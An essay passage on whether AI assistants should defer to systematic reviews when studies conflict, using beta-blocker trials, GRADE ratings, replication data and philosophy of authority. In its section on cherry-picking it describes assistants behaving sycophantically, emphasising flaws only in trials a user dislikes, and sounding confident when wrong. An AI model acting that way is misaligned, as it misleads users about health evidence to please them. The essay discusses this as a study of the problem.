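# Should AI assistants defer to systematic reviews when evidence conflicts?

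## What evidence syntheses are and what deferring to one means

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, judges how far each one can be trusted, and draws a conclusion from the whole set by a method its authors fix in advance. Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, publishes the best-known reviews in medicine. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, does comparable work for climate science. Both produce evidence syntheses, which combine the studies on a question by a stated method. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many of the questions these syntheses address, so their developers have to decide what an assistant should do when a synthesis and some other source disagree.

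Suppose a user has just left hospital after a heart attack with a prescription for a beta-blocker, a drug that lowers the heart's demand for oxygen. The user shows an assistant an announcement by the European Society of Cardiology (2025) about the REBOOT trial. Its investigators randomly assigned 8,505 heart-attack patients in Spain and Italy to take a beta-blocker or go without. All the patients' hearts still pumped fairly well, with an ejection fraction (the share of blood in the left ventricle pumped out with each beat) above 40%. Over a median of 3.7 years, deaths, new heart attacks and admissions for heart failure together came to 22.5 per 1,000 patient-years with the drug and 21.7 without it. The user asks whether there is any point in taking the pills.

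The assistant can also consult a 2021 Cochrane review, *Benefits and harms of beta-blockers versus placebo or no intervention*. The review combined 25 trials with 22,423 participants and concluded that beta-blockers "probably reduce" the risk of death in patients under 75 without heart failure. The risk ratio for death was 0.81, or 81 deaths with the drug for every 100 without it in groups of equal size.

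The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For deaths alone, the REBOOT investigators reported a hazard ratio (similar to a risk ratio, but accounting for timing) of 1.06. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 0.85 to 1.33. Cochrane's interval was 0.73 to 0.90, so a true ratio of 0.88 would fit both. Also, 24 of Cochrane's 25 trials appeared between 1974 and 1999, before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries, so each result could be correct for the patients studied.

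### How a systematic review is made

In *Starting a review*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) describe a systematic review as an attempt to collate all the empirical evidence that fits criteria set beforehand. Reviewers therefore begin with a protocol, in which they state the population, treatment, comparison and outcomes and commit to methods of search, appraisal and analysis. They do this early because reviewers who already know the results could unintentionally choose criteria that let in the studies they like. The safeguard is partial, because the studies usually exist already and experts in the field tend to know them.

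Reviewers next search for studies. Cochrane tells them to look for every eligible study, whatever its language and whether or not a journal published it, because studies with dull results are less likely to be published. The beta-blocker reviewers searched 13 sources up to February 2021, including trial registers and the European and American drug regulators. At least two reviewers, working independently, then select the studies that meet the criteria, and Cochrane will not publish a review by a single author.

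The reviewers must also judge each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. They check whether patients were assigned at random, whether doctors could foresee the next assignment, whether patients knew what they were taking, and how many dropped out. According to The James Lind Library's *A Historical Review of Risk of Bias Assessment Tools*, the tools for this have grown over six decades from informal five-item checklists into structured algorithms. Using them still takes a good deal of judgement. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one review that counted a study as high-risk if it failed on a single item, another that required two failures and a third that required three. They add that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

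If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool them in a meta-analysis. In the common inverse-variance method, each study *i* has an estimate θᵢ (for a risk ratio, its logarithm) with standard error sᵢ, and gets the weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ². The pooled estimate is Σwᵢθᵢ / Σwᵢ. Studies with many events have small standard errors, so they get the most weight. A random-effects model adds a term for real differences between studies, which makes the weights more equal. The calculation doesn't account for whether a trial was well run or whether its patients resemble the person asking. Reviewers consider both in the last step, the certainty rating.

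### How reviewers grade certainty

Most reviewers in medicine rate certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a four-level system that more than 100 organisations have adopted. The table gives the meaning of each level, from BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, and the standard wording for it, from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews that follows the GRADE conventions.

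| Certainty | Meaning | Wording for a treatment that lowers a risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely similar to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | effects are "very uncertain" |

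Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from non-randomised studies normally starts at low, because people who receive a treatment outside a trial often differ from those who do not, in ways that affect how they fare. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give five reasons for rating down, each usually worth one level or two:

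- Risk of bias: most of the information comes from studies with serious flaws.
- Inconsistency: the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies are not quite the ones in question.
- Imprecision: there are few patients or events, so the confidence interval takes in appreciably different effects.
- Publication bias: unfavourable studies have probably stayed in the drawer. Schünemann and colleagues' example is a set of 14 studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, mostly with heavy sponsor involvement, which showed large benefits in only 1,432 patients altogether.

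Reviewers can also raise the rating of evidence, mostly from non-randomised studies, if the effect is very large, if larger doses go with larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. A study with no control group can occasionally earn a high rating. For example, Guyatt and colleagues cite records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels almost never perforate spontaneously in a given month, so a comparison group would have added little.

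Each certainty rating applies to a single outcome, not to the whole review. In the handbook's example of compression stockings on long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in the leg is of high certainty. The risk ratio is 0.10, so stockings would lower a risk of 10 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000. The evidence that stockings reduce swelling is of low certainty, because the investigators used an unvalidated scale and did not blind the people scoring the swelling. An assistant that defers to this review should therefore trust the finding on clots much more than the finding on swelling.

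GRADE also requires judgement. Two competent people can rate the same evidence differently, as BMJ Best Practice acknowledges, and *Core GRADE unpacked* (Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) encourages users to think of certainty as a continuum behind the four labels. The beta-blocker review, for example, rated all 25 trials as being at high risk of bias and the evidence on deaths as moderate certainty, one level below the top. A reader with a present-day patient in mind could reasonably lower the rating another level for indirectness, because the trials are old. "Probably reduces" would then become "may reduce", which would remove much of the conflict with REBOOT without overruling the review.

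### How an IPCC assessment differs

The IPCC does not run its own experiments, and its authors do not normally follow a fixed search protocol with criteria for including studies. Teams of scientists assess the literature on each topic and write chapters. Outside experts, and later governments, comment on the drafts in open review rounds, and governments approve the summaries for policymakers. The conclusions therefore depend much more on the authors' collective judgement, which they must express in a controlled vocabulary.

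The rules for that vocabulary come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these they may derive a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence is a judgement of how sound a finding is, and the guidance warns readers not to treat it as a probability. Where authors can put a probability on an outcome, they use a likelihood scale:

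| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms that authors may use when appropriate.

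The ranges overlap on purpose. For example, "likely" means at least about two chances in three, with no upper limit. A likelihood term used alone also implies high or very high confidence in the finding. An assistant that shortens "likely, with medium confidence" to "likely" therefore overstates the claim.

Mastrandrea and colleagues say that every key finding needs a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how the team got from the evidence to its rating. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussion starts. Teams may not have applied this guidance consistently. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors used the terms inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report, and that the boundaries between the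 scales remain unclear.

### The evidence hierarchy

The idea that a review should outrank a trial comes from the evidence hierarchy, a ranking of kinds of evidence by how well they resist error. The usual order in medicine is roughly this:

1. systematic reviews and meta-analyses of randomised trials
2. single randomised trials
3. cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not receive a treatment
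4. case-control studies, which start from people with and without an outcome and look back
5. case reports
6. expert opinion

There is no official hierarchy of evidence, and researchers have proposed more than 80. In 1979, a Canadian task force published an early one that put evidence from at least one randomised trial at the top and had no separate level for reviews. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2009 table put reviews of randomised trials at level 1a, provided the trials agreed with one another, and a single trial with a narrow confidence interval just below, at 1b. Cochrane's *Why our evidence is trusted* reports wide agreement among researchers and health professionals that systematic reviews are the most reliable health evidence available.

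A ranking of kinds of evidence does not rank individual documents, though. The beta-blocker review is the highest-ranked kind, but it reports doubts about every trial it includes. REBOOT is one level lower. It is large and recent, but its patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug.

### Kinds of conflict

In the heart-attack patient's question, a newer study conflicts with a review, but that conflict depends on which study the user happens to bring. *Beta blockers reduced cardiovascular events in heart attack patients without heart failure* reported that two similar trials in Norway and Denmark, BETAMI and DANBLOCK, found fewer deaths and major cardiovascular events with beta-blockers. If the user had found that result first, the assistant would have seen no conflict.

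Reviews can also conflict with each other. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November, is a meta-analysis of individual records from 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. The records came from five trials, including REBOOT, BETAMI and DANBLOCK. The hazard ratio for death, heart attack or heart failure was 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.07, and the authors concluded that the drugs had not reduced these events. An instruction to trust the synthesis helps only once someone has decided which synthesis to trust, and the newest, the largest and the most relevant may be different reviews.

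Expert commentary may contain an argument worth checking, even when it adds no data. CNIC, the Spanish research centre that coordinated the REBOOT trial, announced that the findings "overturn a treatment paradigm" more than four decades old. That announcement adds no data to the trial. But the trial's lead investigator, Borja Ibáñez, also pointed out that the case for beta-blockers rests on trials that predate modern care, and Cochrane's reviewers had made much the same point about their own evidence.

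The remaining kind is a false conflict, which arises when someone takes "no good evidence" to mean "evidence of no effect". None of the trials in the Cochrane review supplied data on serious adverse events that met the reviewers' standard. An assistant could truthfully tell the user that the review found no evidence of serious harm, but the user would very likely take this to mean that the drug is safe. The European Society of Cardiology used nearly the same words about REBOOT, saying that treatment "showed no evidence of an effect", but that trial had thousands of patients and an interval from 0.89 to 1.22 on the combined outcome, which makes a large benefit implausible. Careful reviewers word the two situations differently. In November 2026 Cochrane's *New evidence questions benefits of turmeric for knee arthritis* announced a review of nine studies whose authors concluded that the supplements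 "may provide little or no clinically important pain relief". That wording describes a tentative finding that the effect is small, rather than a lack of findings.

### What deferring means

Deference comes in degrees. In the strongest form, the assistant replaces its own judgement with the synthesis's conclusion. It may read REBOOT and form a view of it, but that view doesn't influence the answer. In a weaker form, the assistant gives the synthesis heavy weight, but strong enough opposing evidence can still outweigh it. The weakest form is tie-breaking, where the assistant weighs all the evidence itself and turns to the synthesis only if the evidence is nearly balanced.

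The middle degree is hard to define precisely. One option is to weight the results statistically. Combining Cochrane's result for deaths with REBOOT's by the inverse-variance formula, and ignoring the small difference between risk and hazard ratios, gives a ratio of about 0.84, because the older trials carry about six times the weight. Replacing REBOOT with the five-trial meta-analysis gives about 0.86. An assistant that relied only on these figures would still believe that the drug saves lives. To conclude otherwise, it would have to judge that patients treated before 1999 are a poor guide to patients now. That judgement may well be correct, but it is about relevance, which the formula does not measure.

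An assistant can defer to a review in what it believes (the probability it would put on a claim), what it tells the user or what it advises, and it can defer in one of these without deferring in the others. For example, it might think it more likely than not that beta-blockers do nothing for a patient with a normal ejection fraction, but still tell the user that a Cochrane review and a newer meta-analysis disagree, and explain why. It could also advise the user to keep taking the pills until they have spoken to their doctor, since stopping a beta-blocker suddenly can be dangerous and the user's own ejection fraction matters. The REBOOT investigators saw signs of a possible benefit between 40% and 49%.

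GRADE makes a similar division. Its users first rate the certainty of the evidence and then separately rate the strength of a recommendation, which also depends on costs, the balance of benefit and harm, and what patients value. Nearly every informed person would follow a strong recommendation, while a weak one calls for a conversation between doctor and patient. Guidelines can also lag behind the evidence. According to *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026), guidelines in January 2026 still recommended beta-blockers after a heart attack regardless of ejection fraction. An assistant told to "follow the experts" would have had to choose between the guidelines and the latest synthesis.

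There are three main views on how an assistant should handle such conflicts. Default deference means adopting the best synthesis's conclusion whenever sources disagree. Case-by-case weighing means treating a synthesis as one piece of evidence and weighing it with the rest on its merits. Conditional deference means following the synthesis unless one of a stated list of exceptions applies.

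## The case for deferring by default

Evidence-based medicine started with something close to case-by-case weighing and moved towards deference. Gordon Guyatt, a physician at McMaster University in Canada, introduced the term in 1991 for a movement that taught doctors to appraise published studies themselves. According to *Progress in evidence-based medicine* (Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2017), the movement's leaders learned from a decade of this teaching that few clinicians would ever have the skills to assess the evidence behind their practice, and that those who did would seldom have the time. The movement therefore started directing doctors to reviews and guidelines, in which others had already appraised the evidence.

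Cochrane's leaders now make a similar argument about AI. When Cochrane announced a joint position on AI with three other bodies in November 2025, it called evidence synthesis "the cornerstone of trusted, evidence-informed decision making". In *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, Cochrane's chief executive, Soares-Weiser (2026), argues that a systematic review gives people "a much better foundation for decision-making" than a single study that an assistant happens to present. Soares-Weiser has an obvious interest in people relying on Cochrane's reviews, and does not propose a rule for training assistants. But the reasons behind the claim make a serious case for such a rule.

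### Why one striking study is weak evidence

Suppose 20 teams each run a trial of a treatment that does nothing. Each team uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so each has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. About half of false positives point towards harm, so the chance that at least one trial appears to show a benefit is about 40%. The public is much more likely to hear about that trial than about the other 19.

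In 2005 the epidemiologist Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the probability that a statistically significant finding is true:

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested in a field, 1 − β is the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) and α is the significance threshold. If one in four treatments works, R is 1/3. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, a positive finding is then true 84% of the time.

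That figure assumes that only one team ran a trial. If 20 teams did, and a reader knows only that at least one of them found an effect, the probability that the treatment works is 34%, not far above the 25% the reader started with. A reader who saw all 20 results would learn much more. If the treatment worked, about 16 of the teams should have found an effect, so if only one did, the treatment almost certainly doesn't work.

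Ioannidis also allowed for bias, such as selective reporting. He estimated that a positive finding has about an 85% chance of being true if it comes from a well-run trial of a treatment with even odds of working, and 25% or less if it comes from a small early-phase trial. He calculated these figures from assumed inputs, not from a count of real findings. He also expected a meta-analysis of good trials to be only about as reliable as one good trial, so the case for deference depends more on how a trial reaches the reader than on reviews being more reliable than every trial. The 85% applies to a trial that someone picks without knowing its result, but users often bring a study to an assistant because of its result.

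Pooling limits the damage that one lucky trial can do. Here are three invented trials of the same treatment:

| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight (1/s²) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.50 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.61 |
| Second | −0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100 | 1.00 |

The first team would report a 39% reduction in risk, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.99, which just excludes no effect. The inverse-variance formula gives a pooled log risk ratio of:

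(16 × −0.50 + 100 × −0.05 + 100 × 0.00) / 216 = −0.06

The pooled risk ratio is 0.94. Its standard error on the log scale is 1/√216, or 0.068, so the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 1.08 and the treatment may well have no effect. The first trial gets only 7% of the weight. A random-effects model gives it about 13%, but the result barely changes (0.92, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.11). If 100 in 1,000 patients would die without the treatment, someone who read only the first trial would expect 61 deaths with it, while someone who read the meta-analysis would expect 94.

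Striking first results tend to shrink when studies are repeated, even when everyone is honest. With a standard error of 0.25, the first trial could reach significance only if its estimate was at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which means a reduction of about 39% or more. Suppose the true reduction is 10%. A trial of this size will rarely detect it, and when it does, it will overstate the effect about fourfold or more. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will mostly see these overstatements, and the effect will seem to shrink in a larger second trial.

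*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) measured this shrinkage by repeating 100 published psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were half as large on average.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the newest large study, tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in fields such as economics, education and sociology. Most of the repeat studies had large enough samples that they were nearly certain to detect an effect of the original size. Counting each paper once, the claims held up in 49% of the papers. In 40% the repeat showed no clear effect, and in 10% it showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the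 variation in an outcome to about 1%. In laboratory biology, the New York Times (2026) reported that fewer than half of the results from 50 cancer experiments on animals and human cells held up when the experiments were repeated.

These rates don't transfer directly to medical trials. The replicators chose only positive claims, so they expected the effects to shrink somewhat, and the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across their 13 definitions of success. Few of the original studies resembled REBOOT, the heart-attack trial with 8,505 patients. Chance is a strong reason to doubt a small, surprising study, but a much weaker reason to doubt a trial of that size.

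Medicine has examples of misplaced trust in weak research. Djulbegovic and Guyatt cite the thousands of women with breast cancer who underwent gruelling and sometimes fatal bone-marrow transplants because of biased studies. They also credit systematic reviews with helping to overturn decades of advice against putting infants to sleep on their backs, and so preventing sudden infant deaths.

### Cherry-picking by users and by the model

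When researchers have run dozens of studies on a question, a user who wants a particular answer can usually find one that supports it and, perhaps without any dishonesty, show the assistant only that one. If one heart patient brings REBOOT and another brings the Norwegian and Danish trials, an assistant that reacts to whatever it is shown could give them opposite advice. An assistant that defers to the newest meta-analysis would tell both patients about the same pooled result. Djulbegovic and Guyatt make it a founding principle of evidence-based medicine that people should evaluate all the evidence rather than select the parts that favour a claim.

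The assistant can cherry-pick too. Soares-Weiser points out that chatbots search the internet unsystematically, so misinformation can crowd out better sources, and warns of sycophancy, the tendency of models to please users at the expense of accuracy. An assistant that weighs each case on its merits can please users without stating anything false. Every trial has flaws, and the assistant can emphasize them only in trials whose results the user dislikes. Even reviewers differ on how many flaws make a study high-risk, so an assistant that has already read the results can choose the threshold that suits the user.

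A formal scoring tool would not necessarily stop an assistant from tailoring its judgment of the evidence to what a user hopes to hear. Djulbegovic and Guyatt report that by 2002 researchers could choose from 106 systems for rating medical evidence, and that when investigators applied several to the same studies, the ratings ranged from excellent to poor. Cochrane's reviewers have to make similar choices, but they finish the review before the user asks anything, so they cannot tailor it to that user.

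This protection is incomplete, because a user can pick a favourable review instead of a favourable study. The question about beta-blockers already has two reviews with different conclusions. To prevent this, a developer would also have to decide in advance how the assistant chooses between reviews.

### Answers that other people can predict and check

More than a billion people use AI assistants, and many ask about their health. Soares-Weiser cites a British poll of 2,000 people in which one in seven were using chatbots for health advice instead of seeing a family doctor. Nobody can supervise each of these conversations, so it matters whether outsiders can predict what an assistant will tell people.

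Default deference makes an assistant's answers easier to predict and test. Anyone who has read the relevant review knows roughly what the assistant should answer, whoever is asking and however they phrase the question. A tester can compare the answer with the review's published conclusion, which takes careful reading but little knowledge of the field. Testing an assistant that weighs each case on its merits is harder because the tester must already know the right answer, and experts may not agree on one when evidence conflicts.

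Mistakes are also easier to trace when an assistant defers. If it misleads someone, its developer can find out whether the assistant misread the review or the reviewers were wrong, which are faults that need different fixes. Cochrane describes systematic reviews as built on rigour, transparency and replicability, and contends that many AI tools fall short on these principles. An assistant's own weighing of 25 trials is hard to replicate and may change from one day to the next. A doctor, a journalist or a regulator can check a deferring assistant's answer on behalf of users, few of whom will check it themselves. Soares-Weiser acknowledges that many people who read Cochrane's summaries through AI platforms never click through to the original.

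Deferring by default would spread a reviewer's mistake to everybody at once, and critics might object to it for that reason. Weighing evidence case by case carries the same risk, because millions of people use the same model and a flaw in its judgement also reaches all of them. Outsiders have a better chance of finding a reviewer's error, since reviewers have at least published their methods and data.

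### Reporting what nobody knows

Deferring to a review includes accepting the uncertainty it reports. If Cochrane's reviewers conclude that turmeric "may" do little for knee pain, an assistant that defers to them should not tell a user that turmeric is useless. Soares-Weiser counts reporting uncertainty among the main advantages of reviews, whose authors can also identify gaps in the evidence and note relevant studies still under way.

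Researchers can report how precise their own study's result is, but they often cannot know how it fits with the results of other studies. In the first invented trial, the interval of 0.37 to 0.99 reflects the role of chance, but it does not show that two larger trials will find almost no effect.

An assistant's tone may be a poor guide to certainty. Soares-Weiser cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models were 34% more likely to use phrases such as "definitely" and "without a doubt" when giving incorrect information. Newer models may behave differently. Still, users can check an assistant's answer against a certainty rating that reviewers have published and justified.

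Taking a review's certainty ratings seriously also removes some conflicts. If reviewers rated their own finding as low certainty, a large new trial with a different result does not contradict them, and the assistant can describe the trial prominently while still following the review. Most of the remaining conflicts involve findings that reviewers rated as moderate or high certainty, such as the finding on deaths in Cochrane's review of beta-blockers.

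A careful method cannot fully repair flawed trials, such as those in the beta-blocker review, so Soares-Weiser overstates the case by calling the outcome of a systematic review reliable and unbiased. The argument from uncertainty depends only on the weaker claim that reviewers usually disclose such flaws.

### Raz's condition

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained when it makes sense to follow someone else instead of judging for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the central condition of his account, which he called the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, A has authority over B if B is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by treating A's directives as binding than by acting on B's own assessment of those reasons. Raz adds that a legitimate authority's directive replaces at least some of those reasons,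 so B does not weigh the directive alongside them.

Raz was writing mainly about governments and action, but the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended his account to belief. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees with her that people are sometimes rationally required to believe on authority. He says that people who weigh all the evidence again as a precaution do not really trust the expert, just as parents who install cameras throughout the house do not really trust the babysitter.

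Keren also sees an important difference between the two kinds of authority. A government can create a good reason to drive on the left by ordering everyone to do so, but an expert who asserts something can only pass on good reasons to believe it that already exist. A review likewise has no authority beyond its evidence and reasoning. If the trials it includes are fabricated, an assistant that follows it passes on a misleading reason.

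An assistant could give a review a lot of weight and still sometimes overrule it, but on yes-or-no questions this beats always deferring only if the assistant is right in more than half of the cases where it overrules. Suppose that reviewers are right on 900 of 1,000 questions, that an assistant judging alone is right on 700, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 340 questions, and the reviewers will be right on 270 of these and the assistant on 70. An assistant that always followed its own judgement would therefore correct 70 of the reviewers' errors but introduce 270 of its own. Overruling the review some of the time would help only if the assistant could tell which disagreements were likely to be among the 70.

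In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues that laypeople should not use their own reasons about a subject once they have an expert's judgement. He also addresses the problem of what a layperson should do when an expert's claim seems outrageous. An assistant might face this problem if a review reported more deaths than patients. Strict default deference gives the assistant no good way to respond, and a supporter who lets it reject the figure has accepted an exception to deference.

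Philosophers still dispute Raz's account. Raz modified parts of it in *The Problem of Authority*, noting that many had found it implausible. Its most useful feature for AI assistants is that its condition for authority compares the source's judgment with the judgment of whoever might defer to it. A review may have authority over a patient but not over a cardiologist who knows its trials well, and it could lose its authority over AI models as they improve. The founders of evidence-based medicine sent doctors to reviews because doctors lacked the time and skill to assess the evidence themselves. A model can read 25 trial reports in minutes, so only a lack of skill could be a reason for it to defer.

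### What the case assumes

Raz's condition must hold for the questions on which reviews and other sources conflict, and these are not a random sample of all questions. Reviews could be right on 95% of all questions and still be wrong in most conflicts, if conflicts arise mainly when new research has made a review out of date. Supporters of default deference must assume that such conflicts are uncommon.

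They must also assume that reviews are reasonably up to date. Suppose reviewers had finished their search after the first of the three invented trials. Their review would contain only that trial, and the treatment would appear to reduce risk by 39%. A user who brought the third trial to an assistant would have better evidence than the review. If the assistant deferred to the review, it would be relying on one small, striking study, which is the mistake deference is supposed to prevent.

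The case for deferring also assumes that the studies in a review do not share a bias. Pooling averages out chance errors, but not errors that all the studies have in common. If a common flaw lowered each of the three log risk ratios by 0.10, the pooled risk ratio would be 0.85, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.97. The treatment would appear to have a statistically significant benefit, partly because of the flaw. Ioannidis warned that a finding from pooling small, inconclusive studies is probably false if no more than a quarter of the hypotheses in the field are true.

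The replication project in the social sciences gives a milder example. Its highest success rate, 75%, came from pooling each original result with its replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* cautions that this measure includes the original evidence, which was already positive. Capture of a reviewing body could similarly distort a conclusion, however many studies the review covered.

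Finally, the case for deferring depends on an assistant being unable to reliably recognise when a dissenting study or expert is right. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose the assistant could identify 60 of the 70 disagreements in which it was right, and wrongly overruled the reviewers in only 20 others. It would then answer 940 questions correctly, 40 more than if it always deferred.

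## The case for weighing each case on its merits

Under default deference, an assistant may read a large new trial, find little wrong with it and still leave it out of the answer because a review disagrees. Philosophers of science have an old objection to this. Rudolf Carnap, a founder of modern inductive logic, held that a person's degree of belief in a claim should rest on all the relevant evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces this "Requirement of Total Evidence" to a 1950 book. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) gives a recent version, defining the overall support for a hypothesis as its probability given the total evidence.

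By Carnap's principle, an assistant should estimate the probability that a drug saves lives from all the evidence it has. An assistant that always defers uses only the published synthesis. The two estimates are equal only if the assistant's other evidence adds nothing to the synthesis, as when that evidence is a trial the reviewers have already counted. Cochrane's review of beta-blockers could not have counted REBOOT, a heart-attack trial that came four years later, so REBOOT should affect the assistant's estimate.

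Carnap's principle forbids ignoring evidence, but it still allows an assistant to defer to reviews. If the assistant has usually been wrong when it disagreed with them, that record is also part of the evidence. The assistant may conclude from all of it that its own reading of trials deserves little weight, and accept the review's answer.

### Knowledge from outside the trials

Outside knowledge can matter a great deal when interpreting a trial. Worrall (2010), in *Evidence*, describes how the physician Leonard Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups. In July 2000 at the earliest, he had someone say a short prayer for one of the groups. That group had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, with a p-value of 0.01 for the stays, even though the prayer came years after the patients had been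 in hospital.

Under the usual normal approximation, a p-value of 0.01 can multiply the odds in favour of a claim by at most 28. If a new drug had a one in four chance of working, such a result could raise that to about 90%. If the chance that prayer works backwards in time was one in a million, the same result could raise it only to about one in 36,000. The difference comes entirely from what people knew before the trial.

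Meta-analyses can also conflict with each other. Stegenga (2011), in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?*, mentions one which found that praying for other people has a small but significant effect on their well-being, and two others which found no effect. Stegenga also objects that meta-analysts usually leave out most of the relevant evidence, including animal experiments, studies of mechanism and often all non-randomised studies. The statistician Gene Glass had made a similar point in 1976. Three randomised trials that find an effect should be more convincing when 50 case-control studies agree with them than when 50 contradict them.

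### Choices that reviewers have to make

Stegenga also argues that meta-analysis leaves so much to the analyst's judgement that competent people can reach opposite conclusions from the same studies. They have to make four kinds of choice:

- Which studies to include. Analysts must decide how poor or how unusual a study has to be before they drop it, and how hard to look for unpublished results.
- How to measure the effect. Suppose one study finds an outcome in 1 of 2 treated people and 1 of 4 untreated people, and another finds it in 6 of 8 and 3 of 8. The risk ratio is 2 in both, so the studies seem to agree. The differences in risk are 25 and 37.5 percentage points, so by that measure they don't.
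- How to score quality. In 1999 Jüni and colleagues combined 17 trials of one treatment 25 times, using a different quality scale each time. The results differed by up to 117%.
- How to average. A drug that helps men a lot and harms women slightly may appear to help everybody a little if analysts pool the two.

In 2005 the *British Medical Journal* published two meta-analyses of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, in the same issue. One team found no association between the drugs and suicide attempts, and the other found a fairly strong one.

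Stegenga says that such examples show only that meta-analyses can conflict, not that they often do. A protocol fixes the choices in advance, but another team could have written a different, equally reasonable protocol.

Stegenga prefers the approach of Austin Bradford Hill, the epidemiologist who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer when nobody could ethically run a trial. Hill looked at nine considerations, such as whether the association is strong, whether heavier exposure goes with more disease and whether a plausible mechanism exists. A meta-analysis informs one of these, the consistency of results across studies. But Stegenga concedes that the four kinds of choice are even more troublesome in Hill's approach, because no formula combines a mouse experiment with a cohort study. The philosopher Bennett Holman's *In defense of meta-analysis* (2019) replies that several of the usual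 criticisms also apply to other ways of combining evidence. An assistant weighing studies by itself makes all four kinds of choice, usually without writing them down.

### Whether the result holds for the person asking

Even a faultless review may answer a different question from the user's. Worrall argues that a trial tests only whether a treatment, given in a fixed way for a fixed time to selected patients, does better than some alternative. Doctors want to know whether it works for the patients they see, who are often older and sicker, forget doses and may take the drug for decades.

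In the early 1980s, a large trial of benoxaprofen, a once-daily drug for arthritis pain, had impressive results but enrolled only people aged 18 to 65. Many people with arthritis are older. The drug caused a number of deaths from liver and kidney failure among elderly patients and left the market. A meta-analysis of ten such trials would have had a narrower confidence interval but still no data on patients over 65.

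The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2007 that randomised trials are not the gold standard, as Stegenga notes. She argued that a trial can establish that a treatment worked for the people in it, but predicting its effect elsewhere also requires knowing the conditions that effect depends on.

GRADE partly deals with this problem by letting reviewers lower a certainty rating for indirectness, but they have to do so for a broad class of patients. An assistant may know that the person asking is 82 and has failing kidneys, which no reviewer could have known. This is probably the best reason for weighing cases individually, and it doesn't require the assistant to be better than reviewers at judging trials. Worrall goes further and argues that for long-term illnesses, careful records of how patients have fared may be the best evidence available.

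### Reviews as a lens

Some researchers within evidence-based medicine have also stopped ranking reviews above everything else. *New evidence pyramid* (Murad, Asi and colleagues, 2016) revised the pyramid commonly used to teach the evidence hierarchy. It replaced the straight lines between kinds of study with wavy ones, because a good study of a lower-ranked kind can deserve more trust than a bad one of a higher-ranked kind. For example, no randomised trial was needed to establish that hip replacement helps people disabled by arthritis. By contrast, five randomised trials of intensive blood-sugar control in hospital patients, most with inadequate safeguards against bias, gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.25, which is compatible with either substantial benefit or substantial harm.

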